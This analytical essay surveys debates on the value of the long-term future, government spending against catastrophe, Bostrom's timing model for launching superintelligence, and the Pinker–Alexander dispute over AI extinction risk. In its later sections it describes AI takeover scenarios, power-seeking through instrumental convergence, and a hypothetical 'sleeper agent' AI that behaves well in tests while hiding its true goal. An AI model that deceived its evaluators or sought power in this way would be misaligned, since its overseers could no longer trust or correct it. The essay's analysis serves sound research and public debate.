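MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a low F in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives, without war and with very little animal suffering. They think this future, which most people would call a success, could still fall far short of what was possible.

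One reason is scale. They estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Another reason is that societies can make grave moral mistakes without noticing, as many did with slavery. A future society might own digital minds that deserve rights, or it might give them the vote and find that they multiply so fast that human values lose all influence.

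The effects of such mistakes may multiply. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures score at least half that. The blogger James Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives a simpler example in which ten factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35.

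In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, Brobin criticises MacAskill for not allowing any of these factors to be negative, although a civilisation that spread suffering across the galaxy would be worse than no civilisation at all. If F were −10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would worsen the total from −8% to −10%. MacAskill assumes that F is positive. He thinks suffering should probably count for four to ten times as much as comparable happiness, but he still suspects that work on improving good futures has priority, partly because reducing the risk of vast suffering has proved difficult.

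Brobin also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, and work on flourishing would then take priority over work on survival, however intractable it was. He means this as a friendly extension of the argument, but it exposes a weakness, because nobody knows how to count the factors and it is doubtful that they are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better on other questions too.

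### What "10% of the best" means

MacAskill and Moorhouse define these percentages using gambles. A future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's inputs must therefore think that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than what we can expect if we survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that hoping for such a gamble is different from choosing it, because taking large risks on behalf of other people may be very wrong.

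This defines the percentage but gives no way to measure it, because nobody can describe the benchmark future and the score depends on the scorer's moral view. In one of their illustrations, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 if value has no upper limit, and 0.8 if value levels off towards a ceiling. If survivors were certain to reach that utopia and the chance of survival were 80%, the ratio would be about 40,000 on the first view and exactly one on the second.

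MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most views with a ceiling are demanding too. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it, so in practice more is always better. If it applies only to what humanity adds, and we count good and bad separately, a single star system full of suffering among 10²² good ones could cancel more than half of the achievable value. The few remaining easygoing views have odd implications. On some, a tiny shift in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. A reader may still find the 11% gamble harder to accept than these implications.

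MacAskill once put F below 1%, but in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) he puts it at 5 to 10%. With survival at 80%, that lowers the ratio from about 400 or more to between 36 and 76. He changed his mind because of philosophical arguments, without any new observations that could have settled the matter.

In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of discussion on the series. Moorhouse conceded in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the fractions have a "missing mood". The joy and freedom in a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value would be real, and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far, even though the fraction makes that future sound barren.

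### Would people aim for it?

A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet engineers build aircraft all the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the same will be true of morality.

People today agree that health and wealth are good largely because both help with almost any goal. With much better technology, someone who values only pleasure and someone who also values knowledge and friendship would want to build very different worlds. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors, but people may not want advice that challenges their values, just as politicians now choose advisers who share their outlook. Great wealth might not make people generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion.

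MacAskill and his co-author are more hopeful about bargaining. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and those who want as much happiness as possible could take the other galaxies, so each side would get nearly everything it wanted. This is less likely to work if a handful of people hold all the power. Bargaining could also lead to extortion, with someone threatening to create suffering unless others give up resources. If suffering counts heavily enough, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

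### Why choices made now might last

A common objection is that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that past rulers lost control because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or new technologies and rivals upset their plans. He argues that advanced AI could remove all of these limits.

A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it command of the police and army. It could store copies of the AI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept its goals. Leaders might live indefinitely, or design successors who shared their values. The regime wouldn't need permanent control at the start, because if it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then forty. MacAskill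 calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He also thinks that another civilisation might take our place if humans went extinct. If most other mammals survived, he believes another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation, and he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. Preventing human extinction might then be worth 75% less than it first appears. If AI took over, it would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who opposes an AI takeover for the sake of the long-run future is already judging one civilisation to be better than another. This argument is a good reply to people who think survival is the only thing we can usefully influence.

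Brobin accepts that some choices could have lasting effects but sees no evidence that we can tell which ones would be good. Immortal leaders might entrench their errors or learn from them, and a space treaty signed now could be worse than one drafted later with superintelligent help. This uncertainty is a serious problem for detailed plans, but less so for opposition to dictatorship. MacAskill expects a dictator to do badly because people who win absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because they never have to listen to opposing arguments.

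### Viatopia, and who decides

Since nobody knows what the best future looks like, MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to one now. He proposes "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could thrive, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. One version is the "long reflection", a safe and unhurried period in which humanity works out what to do with its resources.

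This is MacAskill's best answer to who decides what counts as flourishing, since it postpones the decision. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in the reflection, when it ends and which options stay open in the meantime. A religious conservative who believes that new technology erodes virtue may not see an open-ended search for better values as neutral.

Multiplying the factors creates a further difficulty, because if a good future requires getting every major decision right, one decision-maker may offer better odds than many. Suppose there are two decisions, each with a 50% chance of going well. If two people each make one independently, both decisions will go well 25% of the time, while one person who is either wise about both or foolish about both will succeed 50% of the time. MacAskill acknowledges this but advises against seeking power for oneself. His reasons, which are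 sensible but come from outside the model, are that people who gain power may not use it as nobly as they expected and that cooperative projects are more likely to succeed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a near-best future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. During the forum week, a participant asked why anyone should steer for an island that, by their own analysis, we will probably miss. It might be better to improve the ship, so that society reliably moves towards better futures. Viatopia is close to that idea, and someone could support it without believing that the best future is 36 or 40,000 times more important than anything else.

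### What MacAskill recommends for AI

Some of MacAskill's recommendations fit the aim of preventing extinction, but others conflict with it. He supports keeping AI systems "corrigible", which means willing to let humans correct them, and limiting what they can do if they misbehave. He also wants them to have good values. He thinks an AI adviser with moral character could object when a leader proposed something wrong, and that if humans lost control anyway, an AI that cared about them might leave them a flourishing Earth. But an AI with strong moral commitments of its own may be harder to correct. Brobin adds that slightly wrong values could do great harm in a system that people trusted for moral guidance.

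MacAskill thinks that considering the quality of the future weakens the case for building superintelligence in a single, closely guarded project, because such a project risks autocracy. Someone concerned only with extinction might still favour one. He wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and armies to buy AI from several suppliers. He also wants new laws and global institutions to expire unless governments renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the satellite network, which countries founded under interim agreements and began to renegotiate after five years.

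MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so early decisions about whether people may own them, or whether they may earn money and vote, could affect most of the lives that will ever exist. He doesn't claim to know the right answers, but he warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early conflicts directly with work on survival, because it could make humans more likely to lose control.

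He fears that space will be governed by a rule of "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to reach distant resources holds them forever. One remedy would be a clause in new treaties requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. In the forum discussion, Moorhouse said he doesn't expect binding treaties to hold, though he thinks other policies are worth investigating.

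MacAskill also gives more weight to disasters that humanity would survive. A nuclear war that killed billions might barely change the odds of extinction, but it could destroy the world's democracies and leave a less cooperative culture behind.

### Whether the work can succeed

MacAskill expects many of these ideas to prove misguided or even harmful, and he calls low tractability the strongest argument against his view. A foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment without anyone's permission, but rules on AI rights or space usually need governments to agree, sometimes against the interests of their own citizens. New fields also take years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive before they mature. Forethought thinks the more neglected kinds of work look better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

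Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. By its estimate, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, while nobody cares that much about how well distant galaxies are used. But this difference also suggests that it is easier to win support for survival. Forethought also argues that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. Since it estimates that flourishing has an advantage in scale of roughly the same size, that advantage could disappear if flourishing is much less tractable than survival.

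One participant in the forum week argued that because so much depends on the quality of the future and so few people are working on it, AI development should pause now to give them time. Moorhouse tentatively replied that an international pause in two years would be better than one today, perhaps ten times better, because by then AI could help with the research. He still supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

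Brobin suggested in the same thread that longtermism puts people off. Moorhouse replied that, in his view, longtermism is "rarely a crux" when choosing among Forethought's topics, because they could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That is plausible for AI-assisted coups, but much less so for the ownership of other galaxies. Appealing to our lifetimes also weakens the case for ranking flourishing alongside survival, since MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour preventing catastrophe. People alive today could lose everything in a catastrophe, while most of the 72 points would go to beings who do not yet exist.

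## Two arguments that leave the far future out

If people alive today could lose everything in a catastrophe, their interests alone might justify work on AI safety. Two recent calculations count only or almost only those interests. The first supports far more public spending on preventing catastrophes, while the second supports launching superintelligence while it still has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

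### What a government should pay

American agencies put a price on saving lives when they assess a road safety or pollution rule. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to events that would kill at least five billion people.

They mostly use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk of at least one over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

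Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that the package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. Each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
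2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest "value of a statistical life" is $7 million. This figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At that price the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

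The package therefore passes. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the value of those years alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are twenty times the cost.

The least certain input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast set of worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They have a better argument for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost.

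No such record exists for AI, and AI work makes up at most $10 billion of the package. The package could pass the test even if that $10 billion achieved nothing. On the cautious inputs, though, the AI work would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe this decade.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI separately. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones ran ten million simulations with a one-off extinction risk between 0 and 2% and wide ranges for how much spending could reduce that risk. When he counted only people alive now, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1%, or some $280 billion a year for the United States, in about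 two-thirds of the simulations.

In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has good data on how much money reduces the risk. Jones's central assumption is that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. So these results give a strong reason to find out whether safety work is effective, and a weaker one to spend 8% of GDP on it.

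The package can also pass a government's test without being the best use of the money. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even with a cut of 0.5 points, the cost per life would be $16,000, four times that of bed nets. A government that routinely spends millions of dollars to save one of its citizens should fund the package, but a donor who wants to save as many people alive today as possible should probably fund bed nets first.

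### Why the longtermist argument asks too much

A government that accepted the longtermist argument would have no reason to stop at $400 billion. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, even a minuscule cut in existential risk justifies enormous sacrifices now. Shulman and Thornley write that such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents live cut off from everyone else and train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on Social Security, medical care and parks.

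They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. They also think longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want.

In their view, longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it already justifies the best measures, and further measures achieve less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts an outbreak and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the combined risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

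Some measures, such as building refuges, would do a lot for the distant future but little for anyone alive today. A refuge might save a few thousand people who could later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would come to $1.65 billion. In their view, longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not lobby governments to spend beyond what citizens will pay for, even in private, because the public may then reasonably fear what longtermists would do with power.

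This compromise works well for vaccines and research grants but less well for delay. Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of technologies that would improve and extend their lives, but they do not quantify that loss. If it is large, a long delay could be the safety measure longtermists want most and still fail a cost-benefit test.

### Launch now or never

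In 2003, Bostrom argued that a small reduction in existential risk would justify a delay of millions of years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, from February 2026, he takes the person-affecting view instead.

His simplest model allows two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

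(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Forgoing superintelligence is not safe either, because without it everyone alive will die within a few decades.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if those lives were also twice as good as ours.

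### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. It is worth waiting as long as the fall in risk does more for life expectancy than the deaths take away. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

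p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which the risk falls.

Suppose the risk that everyone dies starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula gives 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The risk reaches that level after eight months, and launching is then better than waiting in Bostrom's model.

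The best wait before launch is short if the risk falls very slowly or very quickly, and longest at rates in between. With a starting risk of 50%, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting reduces it so little. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first, a discount rate of 3% a year, makes distant centuries of life count for less and so reduces the hurry. The second, that life after superintelligence might be twice as good, increases it. The third is that an extra decade may matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390, which makes it less attractive to gamble with the years people already have. The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row adding one refinement to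 the row above.

| Model | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At that rate of progress, anyone who thinks the risk is at least 50% should want a delay of several years, even if they care only about people alive now. Making the new life even better would not always make it best to launch immediately. Once that life is good enough, all that matters is the chance of living to receive it, and a person can lose that chance by dying during the wait or in a failed launch.

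In a more elaborate model, the pace of safety research can change. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when they can study it and use it in their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, researchers test the system repeatedly. Launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing is then better than fixing a date in advance, provided that those in charge would act on a bad result.

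Bostrom presents all this as one perspective, which "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, require a global enforcement system that turns oppressive, or become permanent. He is less worried about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

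### Longer lives, and for whom

Bostrom's most uncertain assumption is how long superintelligence would let people live. Some readers thought 1,400 years far too low, since the technology might eventually make death optional. Others doubted that medicine would ever extend lives that far. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, Bostrom's formula would lengthen the eight-month wait in the example above to nearly eleven years.

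Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Ordinary medical research or narrower AI might slow ageing, and people who die before then could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Bostrom models a steep fall in death rates without superintelligence and finds that it would make a longer wait best, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is. He replied to the critics that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that few people choose to have their bodies preserved. He added that if AI could speed up the medical research, that would be another reason for any pause to come late.

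The results of similar models change in the same way. Houlden's (2024) *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* extended an earlier model by Jones so that society could pause for safety work and the economy could grow without advanced AI. Allowing for this growth weakened the case for accepting a high risk.

The models also use averages, as if everyone would receive the treatment. Bostrom points out that people differ in how long they can wait. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. But that argument works only if the worst off share in the benefits. Suppose one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest still get 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, which would justify a risk of up to 77% under the simple model. Nine people in ten, however, would gain no extra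 years and face a high chance of immediate death.

One reader raised a worse possibility, in which the powerful align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Death is the worst outcome in the models, so they leave out any future that people would rather die than live through. Including such futures would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps greatly.

### The wish that humanity continue

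The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the models count people's wellbeing and ignore most of their preferences. He cares about future generations, but a calculation limited to existing people's years of life leaves that preference out. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life.

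Bostrom answered similar complaints from other readers. He agreed that people have such preferences and said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one element of a more plausible position and thinks it is worth working out separately, as his earlier papers did with the impersonal view. He also argued that the person-affecting view is closer to how governments behave, since they spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

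This is a good defence of studying the view, but caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. One reader proposed testing the difference by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model, which gives no weight to later generations, is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and life expectancy is 774 years. People willing to make the modest sacrifice of a tenth of those years could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would have halved to 16%.

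Another reader noted that a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same effect on average life expectancy as killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second option monstrous, but it at least leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing a technology to develop. That is true, but anyone who relies on those reasons is no longer deciding by life expectancy alone.

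### Who has to agree

Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper compares a launch to an operation without discussing consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a launch would be imposed on everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says he is not recommending a policy, which Häggström regards as a way to avoid responsibility for an argument that AI companies will find convenient.

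Bostrom observes that what people say they want may differ from what would benefit them, partly because they hold different beliefs about the risk and about life afterwards. Häggström anticipates this answer and calls it paternalism. A majority vote would not settle everything, since it could deny a dying minority a treatment they would gladly risk. Still, whoever wants to expose eight billion people to a new danger should bear the burden of proof. Shulman and Thornley's objection to extreme longtermist policies applies here too. If a democratic government can't impose huge sacrifices on its citizens for the sake of people who may never exist, it can hardly impose a one-in-five chance of death on them for longer lives that most of them have not asked for.

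### What changes when the future counts

On an impersonal view, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If nearly all the value lies after a successful launch, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or a little under 1%, which takes about 29 years. The best wait was eight months when the calculation counted only the life expectancy of people alive now.

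People who hold the two views can therefore agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still disagree by decades about when to launch it. This disagreement also affects safety research. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, since such actors may launch a safer system sooner.

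But the research would also be extremely valuable to people alive today. In Bostrom's basic model with a 20% starting risk, suppose better-funded research made the risk fall by 50% a year instead of 10%. The best wait before launch would rise from eight months to 2.6 years, the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 3.4%, and each person's life expectancy would increase by about 150 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today should be eager to fund that research. They would disagree with the longtermist once the risk reached 3.4%, when they would want to launch and the longtermist would still want to wait.

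## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander on whether AI extinction is speculation

All of these calculations assume a probability that AI will kill everyone rather than deriving one. Shulman and Thornley took theirs from Ord, and Bostrom tried values from 5% to 80%. If these probabilities are guesswork, the recommendations based on them are too, whether or not the far future counts.

In autumn 2026 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued publicly about whether AI extinction is speculation.

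### The exchange

Pinker and Alexander had disagreed about AI for years. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls a 2022 correspondence about GPT-3, an early large language model. Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. He said Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous often enough. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs, and that people should bet on predictions they can check. He denied ever insulting Alexander but stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are preposterous.

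On 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) admitted that he had proposed the debate to confront Pinker with his public writing on AI, which he thought was dishonourable, rather than to find the truth. He also answered the four arguments in Pinker's letter.

Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. He begins with human extinction as Alexander and his co-authors had imagined it, then discusses intelligence, consciousness, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

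Pinker and Alexander agree on policy more than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, points out that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Still, Alexander supports a global pause in AI development, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A one-in-five chance of extinction is a much better reason for a pause than the ordinary dangers of a new technology.

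### Whether intelligence is one thing

Pinker first argues that people who fear extinction treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He instead sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replies that his argument needs only the everyday sense of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He says later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point one will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. Rats and primates that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and newer AI models have improved at translation,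 poetry and forecasting together, often without specific training.

Alexander also reminds Pinker of his past predictions about AI. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at problems such as adding one trophy to two, which GPT-4 then solved. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander writes, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

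Alexander clearly has the better argument about forecasting. But Pinker's remark about experiments still holds, because an AI that wanted to build new weapons or factories would have to test them, and some tests take months no matter how clever the tester is. Alexander accepts a version of this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, his fullest statement of his views, from June 2026. He gives a 50% chance that getting from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year will take under ten years, and a 25% chance that it will take over fifty, partly because new technology has always required so much tinkering. The need for experiments could therefore give people decades to notice a problem, though it wouldn't stop machines from surpassing them.

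### Why a machine would want power

Pinker's second argument, from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and that having this ability does not give a system any particular goal. He argued that humans compete for dominance because they evolved by natural selection, while engineers design machines for other purposes. A reader's comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes him mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

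The commenters answered with "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to cure cancer would do better with more money and computers, and worse if somebody switched it off, so it could seek power without lusting for it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the strongest version of this case in *The Problem*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected result of building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction.

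Instrumental convergence disposes of Pinker's joke, but Thorstad doubts that it can support so much. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

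The extinction argument needs the third claim, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he works for a salary. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and most would not enjoy it.

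Defenders usually argue for the third claim by appealing to misalignment, meaning goals that people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad replies that a little misalignment isn't enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to humanity's disempowerment, or that values something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

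The usual evidence comes from experiments in which training went wrong. An agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were plentiful, began collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such simple systems about models trained on nearly all of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, on the grounds that this would cause needless harm.

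Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Thorstad focuses on the best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, the theorem is that most possible goals in a simplified model favour keeping one's options open. Thorstad argues that this does not establish the third claim either.

His distinction is valuable, but the GPT-4o test is weak evidence. It shows that the model can give the right answer, but a system that planned to harm people could give it too. Thorstad concedes that such a system would be unlikely to reveal its plans. He has also shown only that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim, not that the claim is improbable. Bensinger and colleagues are so confident that they need something like proof that a wide range of systems would behave this way. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at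 one in five needs only a fair chance that one such system appears and that nobody, including the people running other AI systems, can stop it.

### Far-fetched scenarios and the dates in "AI 2027"

Pinker's favourite target is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that follows an instruction to make paperclips until it has used up our bodies as raw material. *Enlightenment Now* mocked the story for requiring engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to put it in charge of the world untested. It also mocked the idea that the machine could transform matter at will yet be too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

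Alexander's worry applies even to an AI that understands what its makers meant. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he describes one trained to bake cake whose actual goal is to make a peculiar crystal of sugar and fat. It can predict that its makers would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it bakes cake and waits, like a Soviet sympathiser who spends years as a model American officer. He calls such systems "sleeper agents". Testing might not expose them, because they would behave well in tests.

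The November essay attacks a newer story, *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. In the "race" ending, the new system appears aligned, cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. In a second ending, developers slow down and humanity survives.

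Pinker remarked in late November that 2027 was about six weeks away. But 2027 was the project's most likely year for the decisive advances in AI, and the extinction in its scenario comes three years later. He acknowledged that the co-authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027. Alexander says he gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as they do in the scenario. In June 2026 he estimated a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

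So far the schedule has held up better than a sceptic would have expected. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that on 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to match the employees of an AI laboratory, would arrive in 2027 if nothing changes course. This is still a prediction, and the forecasters are assessing their own forecast. The extinction ending cannot be confirmed or refuted before 2030.

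Pinker is right that the ending is far-fetched. But each added detail makes a story less likely, so a story this detailed is unlikely even if extinction is probable. This limits what he can prove by ridiculing one scenario. Still, if every route to extinction that anyone spells out seems to require the AI to get lucky several times, that should lower our estimate of extinction too.

### Alexander's one in five

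Pinker reports Alexander's estimate of the risk as between one in five and one in three. Alexander gave the two figures in different years, about 33% in March 2023 and 20% in June 2026.

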